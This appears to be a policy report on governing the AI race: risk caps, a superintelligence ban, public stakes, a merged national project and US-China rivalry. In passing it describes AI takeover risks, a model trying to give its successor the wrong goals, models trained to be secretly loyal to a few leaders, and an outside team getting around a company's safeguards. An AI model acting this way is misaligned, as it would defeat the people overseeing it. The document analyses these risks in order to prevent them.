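The first three options limit speed because it is easier to measure than danger, while the fourth limits the danger itself. Several outside assessors would get employee-level access to each company and estimate the chance that the company's work over the coming period would cause an irreversible catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and forbid any company to exceed roughly 1% a month.

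A company could then decide how to stay below the limit. It could slow down, or switch to a safer design that needs ten times as much compute. If it caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, it could withdraw that model, which would help more than developing the next one slowly. A company that found a cheap way to reduce the danger could move faster, so companies would compete somewhat less on speed and more on safety.

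The 1% comes from an example in which the AI Futures Project supposes that three companies race through an 18-month takeoff period, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If the risk were spread evenly, each company would contribute about 2.6% a month. The project guesses that a well-run cap could lower the total risk to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1% risk, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99^54, or about 58%. The total risk is about 42%, close to the 40% in the example. The early months would probably be safer than the later ones, so the highest limit for any one month would have to be above 1%.

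A monthly limit also allows more total risk if development takes longer. If the cap stretched the takeoff period to 30 months, a risk of 1% per company per month would add up to about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the average monthly risk per company would have to be just under 0.6%. A government that used this option would therefore need to limit total risk as well as monthly risk.

Gan's model isn't independent evidence for the drop to 40%, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would produce that drop. The safety spending calculations above therefore also depend on the forecasters' guess.

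Assessors would struggle to make such estimates. METR, which evaluates AI models, already publishes assessments based on information from several companies, but these assessments contain no numerical risk estimates. It is also hard to say exactly when a takeover becomes irreversible. If the definition requires a billion deaths, the government may have lost the power to intervene long before then. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre, would be more useful but harder to define.

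Companies would press the assessors for low estimates. They might also neglect research that would make AI safer in several years, because it would not lower this month's estimate. An assessor who looks only at one company's work may miss the danger that others will steal or copy the model.

The AI Futures Project considers a risk cap the best option if a government runs it well, but the slowest to prepare and the easiest to abuse. Risk estimates depend on expert judgement, so a company would find it very difficult to prove that its estimate was unfairly high. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, companies have reason to worry about this. A government could make abuse less likely by publishing how it estimates risk and letting companies appeal to a court, though appeals would slow down a process that has to keep up with rapid changes in AI.

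### Banning superintelligence

A ban would stop development at a certain point instead of slowing progress toward it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

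In principle, a ban weakens the race more than any other rule, because no company can profit from being first to build something illegal. But it has this effect only if developers expect it to last. A company that expected the next Congress to repeal the ban would want to stay as close to the legal limit as possible, so that it could start ahead of its rivals.

The most immediate objection concerns the definition. Regulators can't wait until a company has built a superintelligent model to find out whether it broke the law, so they need earlier signs, such as the Act's precursor traits. If the list of traits is too broad, it will cover ordinary products, which is the complaint Reason magazine makes in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). If it is too narrow, it may not cover a dangerous model.

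In November Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This is close to the strictest version of the age limit, in which companies could use no AI for AI research. Models already write most of the code at the major AI companies, so even this ban would disrupt their work. Inspectors would also have to decide which kinds of help from models were still legal. The AI Futures Project considers the nine-month limit more sustainable.

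Another objection is that a ban gives up the benefits of superintelligence along with the risks. Bostrom's argument that delay leads to more deaths is much stronger against a ban with no end date than against a pause of a year or two. Congress could answer this objection by stating what evidence of safety would lead it to lift the ban. But whoever judged that evidence would face the same difficulties as the assessors in the fourth pacing option.

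A department that decides which AI systems are legal would have great power over the industry. If the law exempted the government's own work, only the state could develop the most powerful models, and the ban would remove the private competitors that might have checked its power. Developers abroad could also continue unless their governments adopted similar laws.

### The forms compared

Audits and simple release gates are politically easier than limits on speed, but they do less to weaken the race. The limits on speed that are quickest to introduce are also the hardest to use against a single company. A government therefore has reason to start with a pause or compute shares, even if it would eventually prefer a risk cap.

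| Form | Does it weaken the race? | How much preparation does it need? | What goes wrong if it is run badly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audits | No, though they can make development safer | Little to hire auditors, more to agree on good standards | Companies pass easy audits, and officials stop looking for other dangers |
| Release gate | Only slightly, and only if the evaluator can block a model | Tests, staff and a public threshold | Queues reward whoever submits first, while companies use untested models internally |
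| Temporary pause | Yes, while it lasts | Almost none for the simplest version | Companies rush before it starts, and safety research stops |
| Minimum shares of compute | Yes, but companies can still compete for chips | Auditors inside companies and a trial period | Companies pass off research as customer service or publish useless safety work |
| Older models for AI research | Partly, and most when progress is fast | Auditors who can recognise AI research | Companies disguise research as ordinary programming |
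| Cap on risk | Yes, if the estimates are accurate | The most: skilled assessors and a method that does not yet exist | Companies pressure the assessors, or the government punishes a company it dislikes |
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes, if developers expect it to last | A workable definition and a body to enforce it | It outlaws ordinary products or misses the dangerous ones |

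## National projects and state ownership

A government that regulates AI companies leaves them as rivals and tries to change what they gain by going faster. It could instead buy stakes in them, or combine them into one project and end the race between them. Most ownership proposals of 2026 were about money, jobs and corporate power, but they would also affect the risk of catastrophe.

### Four kinds of state control

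People use "nationalisation" for at least four arrangements:

- Part ownership: the state holds shares, while the companies keep their managers and go on competing.
- Close contracting: the state buys so much from a company that it can influence what the company builds and how it guards its models.
- Forced merger: the state puts the researchers and compute of several companies under one management.
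- A new state laboratory: the government hires its own researchers and trains its own models, much as the United States built Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, from "soft" nationalisation, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing. He rejects both and prefers broad taxes or general regulation. For the race, though, the number of remaining competitors matters more than the type of nationalisation. A new state laboratory would add a competitor if the companies carried on as before.

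Contracts give the state limited control. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, notes that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits on military use before it tried to renegotiate them. In the dispute that followed, each side could walk away but could not make the other do what it wanted.

During that dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that is also the most likely route to a merger. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Act lets the executive control the distribution of materials, services and facilities, and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. A president could order the leading developers to work on one project and direct the country's AI chips to it. Nobody outside the project could then train a frontier model, even though the companies would still belong to their shareholders.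 It is contested whether a president could do all this without Congress or the courts.

### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner" in the leading AI companies. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had been pitching government ownership to officials since early 2025. But the remark surprised some of the leading firms, according to *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

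Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan on 18 June.

| | The idea discussed by Trump and OpenAI | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | Perhaps 1% to 5% | 50% |
| How the public gets it | Companies donate shares | A one-off tax that companies pay in shares |
| Who votes the shares | Undecided | A commission of seven |
| Use of the money | A public fund that could pay citizens | Payments to everyone, and later services such as health care and housing |

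The reasons for giving the government a stake in AI companies vary as much as the proposed sizes. OpenAI wants more people to share in the growth from AI, and Nolan notes that a small donation before a stock market listing would also buy political goodwill cheaply. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion, and suggests that Trump is demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes him as a dealmaker looking for profit. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon wants the government to force AI companies to hand over half their equity.

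In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that developers built their models, mostly without permission or payment, from books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people produced. Sanders concludes that the public should own part of the result, as Alaskans share in their state's oil revenue. Sanders also mentions the fear that AI could come to act independently, "with potentially catastrophic consequences", and wants the public to be able to slow it down.

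Others on the left would go further. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict that their own products will cause mass unemployment can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. After readers took the column for a plan to rescue the companies' owners, a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, said the owners should get next to nothing. It also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. But seizing the companies would bring that same security state into their management, so expropriation would remove this danger only if civilians kept control.

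### Whether a public shareholder would slow the race

A non-voting public stake in AI companies would have almost no effect on the race between them. In Gan's model, a lab's willingness to delay depends on the winner's prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. If the public took half of every company, the winner's prize and the losers' profits would both halve, so that share and the 8.3% threshold at which a racing lab accepts a month of delay would stay the same.

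A public body that owned half of every large AI company would earn the same whichever of them won, so it would have no reason to want any of them to hurry. It could use its votes to slow them all down at once, as a common rule would. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Sanders bill would let the commission use its voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the commission's members from a bipartisan list that Congress supplies, and the Senate would confirm them.

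The commission would also have a reason not to slow the companies down. The fund would start with about $7 trillion in shares and pay a 5% annual dividend of $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American. If a pause halved the share prices, the payment would fall to about $500, and voters would notice that sooner than a lower chance of catastrophe. In Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objects to smaller stakes on similar grounds, fearing that a government with shares would focus on its returns and neglect the public interest.

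The existing federal portfolio somewhat supports this worry. By 1 December the government held stakes in 41 companies, and Trump had reportedly raised the idea of investing in Nvidia, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so a government that owned part of it would lose money by limiting compute. Fortune (2026) found that when the government took its stake in the chipmaker Intel, it gave up profit-sharing and clawback terms attached to an earlier grant. There are no public securities filings for the government's stakes in privately held firms.

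A future administration would inherit any shares and voting rights the current one acquires. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how to use such stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election. Anyone designing a public stake should therefore assume that their opponents will one day vote the shares.

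### The case for a single project

The best-known forecast of a state takeover is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the US government would be asking by about 2026 or 2027 whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought it would look more like defence contracting, or a joint venture between the AI companies, the cloud providers and the state, than literal nationalisation.

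His argument was partly that a start-up could not protect or responsibly command a superintelligence. A single project would have no domestic rivals, so no American company could overtake it by skimping on safety. It could use the government's defenses against foreign spies. If it pooled the country's compute and got well ahead of China, it could use part of its lead for safety work at the most dangerous moment.

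By December 2026 the first half of the forecast had largely come true. Besides Hegseth's threat, Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Altman as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". In the same article, the head of the defence software company Palantir warned that AI companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. But the government had not merged any frontier developers, and each company still runs its own training under the White House Accord. The forecast runs until the end of 2028. For a fair test, a large defence contract shouldn't count as "the project" if the other companies are still free to train rival models.

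In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that a merger is inevitable. They accept that rising training costs will push towards fewer developers, but argue that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. Competition law also discourages monopolies, and a government can get what it needs for national security through contracts. They worry more that one company could automate AI research and pull so far ahead that nobody can catch it. A government could prevent this by requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

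They then ask whether a merger would be a good idea, and look at four effects.

### Racing between Western companies

A single project would remove most of the competitive pressure between companies. In Gan's model, two racing labs are less dangerous than three, although the model does not merge their compute. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would reduce the pressure, but they expect a smaller benefit. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and regulation could reduce racing without a merger. Competition also has benefits. Companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may build safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer.

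The Fable 5 case is an example of scrutiny from another company, since Amazon researchers found the way around Anthropic's safeguards. In a merged project, they might have reported to the same managers who had approved the launch. But events since 2024 give less support to the idea that regulation could slow AI research without a merger, because the United States still has no binding federal limit on the speed of that research. Anyone who expects this to continue should see more benefit in a merger than Hadshar and Davidson do.

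### Racing with China

A bigger American lead over China would leave more time to slow down later, so speeding up now could in theory make the race less intense. Pooling American companies' compute would increase the lead, unless China did the same.

Suppose three equal American companies are each 12 months from AGI, and three equal Chinese companies are each 18 months away. Suppose also, as in Gan's model, that quadrupling compute doubles research speed. Pooling three companies' compute would then make research about 1.7 times as fast.

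| | United States finishes | China finishes | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Only the United States merges | Month 6.9 | Month 18 | 11.1 months |
| Both merge | Month 6.9 | Month 10.4 | 3.5 months |
| Both merge, and reorganisation costs the United States 4 months | Month 10.9 | Month 10.4 | None, since China finishes first |

If both countries merge their developers, AGI arrives sooner and the United States has less time to spare. Real companies have different skills and duplicate some of each other's work, so the numbers are only illustrative. The result depends mainly on how China responds, and Hadshar and Davidson think a Western merger would probably prompt China to speed up. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips.

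If a government justifies merging AI projects into one as a way to beat China, its leaders will probably find it harder to stop at the crucial time, even with a comfortable lead. The case for a single project assumes that the people in charge will use the lead to work on safety, but they may have got their jobs by promising to win.

### Protecting the weights

Thieves who want a frontier model can choose the least secure developer. If three companies have equally good models and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 27%, assuming the thefts are independent. A merged project would be safer even if thieves tried twice as hard and had a 20% chance of success, but less safe if their chance rose above 27%.

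Hadshar and Davidson think that centralising AI development in a single project could either strengthen or weaken security. A single project could have more money and the government's best defences, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Having fewer projects would reduce some weak points, such as the number of security systems, but others, such as the number of employees and buildings, depend on total size, so one huge project could have more of them than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson expect centralisation to protect better against ordinary criminals and weaker states than against China, which has both the skill to attack one well-defended target and a strong reason to do so.

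The government could also provide or require strong security for several companies. That would bring much of the benefit without a merger, though voluntary standards like those Winter and Bullock propose might not be enough.

### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson think the greatest danger of a single project is that it could concentrate power. Competing developers limit one another's power because each has the expertise to notice when another is doing something wrong, and a reason to say so. They also compete to sell their best models, which gives the rest of society access to them. A single project could keep its best model for itself because it would have no domestic competitors to fall behind.

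A merger would also bring the project closer to the government, because the president's office can work much more closely with one project than with five. The few people in charge would then have both the state's ordinary powers and the most capable AI. Hadshar and Davidson worry that those people could use both to seize power permanently. For example, they could train the models to be secretly loyal to them, and there would be fewer independent experts to discover this.

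The government could build in protections by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, making the project publish what its AI can do, and banning it from lobbying or investing in the media. But while a company with rivals would lose customers if it refused to sell its best model, only the rules would discourage a monopoly from refusing. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make a project obey such rules once it is very powerful, and have not seen a convincing plan.

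After Anthropic objected to certain uses of its AI by the Pentagon, the administration blacklisted it, but the company could still sue and sell to other customers. Staff at a state project who objected to the same uses would have neither option, and they would have no other developer to join.

### Why they lean against a merger

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralisation is probably harmful. They are more confident that nobody should feel sure it would be good. They think it would greatly concentrate power without much reducing the risk of loss of control, because faster Chinese development would offset the benefit of less racing at home.

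Their conclusion depends on how they weigh the dangers, and they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75% for an all-out race might accept a much greater risk of dictatorship to lower that chance. They also list ways they could be wrong about the facts: regulation may fail to restrain Western companies, China may lack the compute to respond, or only a single project may be able to keep its weights safe.

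They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. A well-run merger and well-regulated competition both need a competent government, so a country that could not manage one would probably struggle with the other. This weakens the argument for choosing a national project on the grounds that regulation will fail.

### Centralising only the first stage

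Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise in which a central project does only safety testing and pre-training, which has traditionally been the most expensive stage. Private companies would get access to models close to the project's best, adapt them to particular uses, and compete to sell them.

The companies would no longer race to train the largest model, and customers would still have a choice of suppliers. If the companies adapted the models on the project's own computers, the weights would never have to leave those computers. The project would have fewer ways to use its power, because it would depend on other firms to reach the public.

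The weakness of limiting the project to pre-training is that, since o1, developers have gained much of a model's capability after that stage. If private companies could do the later work freely, part of the race would move there. If the project also did this work, it would again be building nearly the whole model. The project would also have the strongest model before anyone else, so someone outside it would have to check how it used the model.

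The reverse arrangement would leave training to several companies but require a central body's approval before any of them trained a significantly more capable model. This would preserve more independent expertise and still let the government limit the pace of development. It is closer to regulation than to a national project, and it would need the same inspectors and thresholds as regulation.

### Safety features in a hurried start

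Hastings-Woodhouse recommends seven safety features for any government effort to centralise AI development, but takes no position on whether centralisation is wise. Only some of the features could be ready within weeks of a sudden decision to centralise.

| Feature | What could start within weeks | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of danger to leaders | Regular reports and a channel for dissent | Legal protection for whistleblowers |
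| Emergency pauses | Authority for any researcher to stop a training run | Agreed thresholds and tests for extreme dangers |
| Oversight board | A group of advisers | An act of Congress that makes the board's decisions binding |
| Audit and risk monitoring | An internal team | Auditors who also understand AI |
| Planning for foreign crises | Staff from existing agencies | Detailed plans for theft, war scares or an attempted coup |
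| Verification research | A budget and a host laboratory | Working technology, with early prototypes after about 18 months |
| Limits on AI research by AI | A cap on how much models may speed up the work | Enough people to review what the models do |

The right to stop a training run looks the easiest to introduce. Even a junior researcher could halt a run immediately, and increasingly senior people would have to approve longer pauses. Toyota gives its production-line workers a similar right to stop the line. Stopping the computers is simple, but a researcher would need courage to do it in a project that believes it is months ahead of an enemy. Without legal protection, researchers might never use the right.

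Hastings-Woodhouse would also require the technical staff to make a "safety case" before each major stage, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe. The board would have to approve it by a supermajority. The paper concedes that nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed the rule would probably have to pause. A hurried government would be tempted to drop this requirement first, because it would stop the project from doing what the government set it up to do.

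The board is even harder to set up at short notice. Hastings-Woodhouse models it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations to the Department of Energy, the AI board could forbid a training run. Congress would have to grant that power, and a president in a crisis might not want to ask for it.

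### Starting early or in a crisis

A national project that began years before AGI could test its reporting channels, recruit auditors and have its board confirmed by the Senate. At that stage it would depend on human researchers for most of its work, so if hundreds of them refused to continue, its leaders would have to listen to them or slow down.

If a national project began in a crisis and AI could already do most AI research, a few loyal officials with enough chips might be able to dismiss staff who objected and continue without them. The remaining staff might also be too few to follow what the models were doing. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if AI made development 30 times faster, humans might need 30 times as many hours of review to keep up. Dissent channels and the right to stop a training run depend on people being close enough to the work to see a problem.

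But an early project would also concentrate power sooner, give China longer to respond, and end competition before anyone knew whether the danger justified it. A government could avoid these problems by preparing the checks without starting the project. Congress could protect whistleblowers, create the board and fund verification research now, and apply the board's rules to any government AI project that a later president started. This preparation might make a government takeover more likely by making it seem safer. But a crisis could lead to one anyway, and the checks would then already be law.

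### Whether a project can stop

The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that several of its scientists later blamed its haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. They had accepted, for instance, a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

In late 1944, Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around the end of that year, and is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. He later recalled that many colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would end the war with Japan or feared for their careers. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had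 never worked harder to speed up the project than in the months after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

Some scientists did object. The Franck Report of June 1945 argued against a surprise attack on Japan, and Leo Szilard organised a petition in July. The government's formal scientific advisers were a panel of four physicists, who were not full members of the committee they advised and could not bind it. The project tested its first bomb on 16 July, and the United States dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later.

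This evidence is weaker than it first seems. The United States was still at war with Japan, so the bomb had a military use even without a German rival. States have also scaled down such projects. In 1942 the German army gave up its leading role in nuclear research because it did not expect a weapon in time to affect the war. The difference may be that the German project looked unlikely to succeed soon, while by 1945 the American one had spent nearly $2 billion and was close to finishing. An AI project would also be close to success when it faced its most important decision about whether to stop. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) warns that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray, and they do fail in one important way. A sufficiently capable model could be dangerous while its makers are still testing it, whereas a finished bomb does nothing until somebody uses it.

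The hydrogen bomb is a closer test of whether expert advisers can stop a project. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the bomb. The following January, President Truman ordered the work to continue. The scientists had a formal role, technical knowledge and time to make their case, but no power to block the project. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have that power, because the project could not move to the next stage without its vote. A president who wanted to go ahead would have to persuade the board or get Congress to change the law, and either would take time.

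## Government support for a race between states

Fear of a foreign rival, which drove the Manhattan Project, can also lead a government to hurry AI companies without merging or buying them. The companies then face pressure from the state as well as from one another, and officials start to treat any delay as helping the rival.

### How a state joins the race

A government can support an AI race by subsidising AI, buying it for the armed forces, removing rules in the name of speed, or keeping chips from its rivals. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* calls this the commission's top recommendation that year.

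The government has not set up such a programme, but it has adopted the aim of winning the race. The essay *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes President Trump as saying that America started the AI race and "is going to win it". His administration's 2025 AI Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the administration wants to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to victory. The plan also recommended research on controlling AI models, and government tests of the most capable ones, so it did not treat all safety work as an obstacle.

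Companies encourage governments to see AI development as a race between states. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". A company that wants fewer rules benefits from such a warning whether or not it is accurate.

How much government money speeds up the race depends on who gets it. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a lab accepts a month of delay only if the delay lowers the hazard by at least 8.3%. If the government offered military contracts worth as much as the prize and gave them all to the winner, the prize would double and the threshold would rise to 10.8% by Gan's formula. If the three labs shared the contracts equally regardless of who won, the threshold would fall to 5.8%, because winning would account for less of what each lab stood to gain.

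Removing rules takes away the means of slowing every developer at once, though it doesn't increase the reward for winning the race. Rivalry between states also makes it harder to design a rule that slows every developer. A limit on all American companies applies equally to developers within the United States, but it restricts only China's competitors.

### The argument for racing

People who want the United States to race usually rely on three premises:

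1. A rival will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, whatever the United States does.
2. Coming second would be disastrous, because the winner could dominate everyone else.
3. The leader can convert its lead into safety by slowing down when the danger is greatest.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a national project relied on the third premise. He added that a lead would let the US government negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

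Even a government that takes the loss of control seriously could choose to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) opposes racing but gives an example in which a state would still do so. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. The US government considers that as bad as losing control of its own system, whether China loses control or uses the system to dominate the world. A government that cares only about the survival of its own state will choose the 10% risk.

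Small changes to the example reverse its result. Holding back would be safer if racing also brought more than an 11% chance of an equally disastrous war, or if an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%. The example also treats Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction. Most of humanity would have good reason to disagree, though a government might see it that way.

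### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous for three reasons.

The earliest danger is war. If an American system could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres. China would not have this reason if it did not understand what the system could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States could try to work in secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. China might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead that gave it time to work on safety.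 Security good enough to stop Chinese spies from stealing the research would protect the American lead, but it would also make an attack more attractive.

Racing also makes it more likely that the winner will lose control of its AI. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for other countries to catch up, and such rapid improvement leaves very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Finally, a system that could overpower foreign armies would also let the few people in charge of it overpower their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

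This is a strong reply to the claim that a state could use its lead in AI to improve safety. Anyone who expects AI to give a state a decisive advantage should also expect its rival to resist and the technology to be hard to control. The argument doesn't apply to someone who expects large but gradual military gains from AI, but Katzke and Futerman answer that other states could then keep up, so coming second would not be a disaster.

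They also dispute that a rival will build superintelligence regardless of what the United States does. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, that state should get 2 and the other 0, although the paper's table swaps these two numbers. With these numbers, each state would hold back if it thought the other was more than one-in-nine likely to do the same.

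That low threshold comes from the chosen numbers. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need better than even odds that the other would hold back. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, no amount of trust would make restraint the better choice. A leader who would personally gain from winning might rank the outcomes that way, even if the country would be safer without a race. Katzke and Futerman therefore show that a race isn't inevitable, but not that the governments involved would prefer to avoid one.

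### Three ways to lose

In October 2026, Rendall and his co-authors set out three risks for a country that races: its rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and AI may escape human control.

They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, a strike might not destroy the project, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon also thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. But a government that wrongly fears a disarming strike may still attack first in a crisis.

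A war could also start through miscalculation. Each side can count the other's missiles, but tests of AI are imprecise, so both might believe they would win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had disabled its systems. China's claim to Taiwan, where many AI chips are made, makes such miscalculations more dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues answer Aschenbrenner by listing what would have to go right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence before China attacked. It would then have to persuade China to accept its safety regime, or disarm China without unacceptable harm. American leaders would also have to want to use their lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. The White House Accord shows some interest in safety, but it does not limit the speed of AI development.

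This weakens the claim that a lead can be turned into safety, since somebody still has to use the lead for that purpose. It does not show that a smaller lead would be better. Aschenbrenner is right that a lead has some value, because a country that is level with its rival can't slow down alone without falling behind. But the effort to enlarge the lead may use up the time and trust that safety requires.

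Rendall and colleagues suggest that states could share safety methods even if they cannot agree on anything else. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Similarly, no country wants its rival to lose control of an AI system. But unlike these devices, which don't make weapons more powerful, research that makes AI more reliable can also make it more useful to an army, so governments would probably share only some of it.

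### How long a lead lasts

Abiri examines the argument that governments should set aside safety rules to win the race. Doing so would make sense only if the rules caused serious delay, the speed gained produced a lasting lead, and winning made the country safer overall.

The evidence against a lasting lead is mostly from 2024 and early 2025. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Ideas had spread through published models, theft and researchers who changed jobs. Scores on any one test converge as the leaders approach the maximum, so these figures may exaggerate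 how far China had caught up.

A lead of a few months could still matter a great deal during a fast takeoff. In Gan's scenario, a rival three months behind the winner would be only halfway up the capability scale when the winner reached the top. So Abiri gives good reason to doubt that the United States can build a long lead, but doesn't remove the fear of coming second.

Abiri is also only partly right that rules need not cause much delay. The median time that American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and reforms to speed up reviews. This shows that a well-funded regulator can work faster, but ten months is still longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI. Abiri also reports that a Chinese security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. This is good evidence that China regulates its own companies,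 but also that a rule can delay a release for as long as a lead lasts. A delay before release matters less than a delay in research, though, because the company can keep developing its next model while it waits.

The stronger argument against racing concerns security. If rivals can copy a dangerous model within months, the country that built it will soon face rivals with the same capability. Skipping safeguards to build it sooner then creates danger at home and abroad for only a brief advantage. The exception would be a lead that let the winner disarm everyone else before they caught up, but Katzke and Futerman warn that the prospect of such a lead could provoke a preventive attack.

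The case for racing therefore depends on a lead over China that lasts long enough for serious safety work but doesn't frighten China into attacking or speeding up. Such a lead is possible, but people who favour racing usually just assume it.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The claim that China will build superintelligence anyway is partly a claim about what China is doing now. The table lists evidence collected by Abiri, by Rendall and colleagues, and by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

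| Date | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | A government plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | China wants to lead in AI generally |
| July 2023 | China requires security assessments for public generative AI, but drops a stricter licensing plan | Officials accept some delay, but not too much |
| February 2025 | The computer scientist Gao Wen calls AI a "strategic commanding height" in the *People's Daily* | The party's newspaper presents AI as a contest between major powers |
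| Autumn 2025 | Alibaba's chief executive announces a roadmap to superintelligence and investment of over $53 billion | At least one large company has the goal |
| October 2026 | Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race | The state is not visibly sprinting |

In work that first circulated in May 2025, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh traced the origins of the claim that China is racing to superintelligence and concluded that it was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That explains why Americans believe the claim, but it could still be true even if the people promoting it had a stake in it.

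Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would have reason to stop them. But a country that is behind may publish its models to win users, and a secret state project would leave few public traces. The low investment figures for 2024 are also poor evidence of intentions, because they leave out state spending and because American controls limited what Chinese companies could buy.

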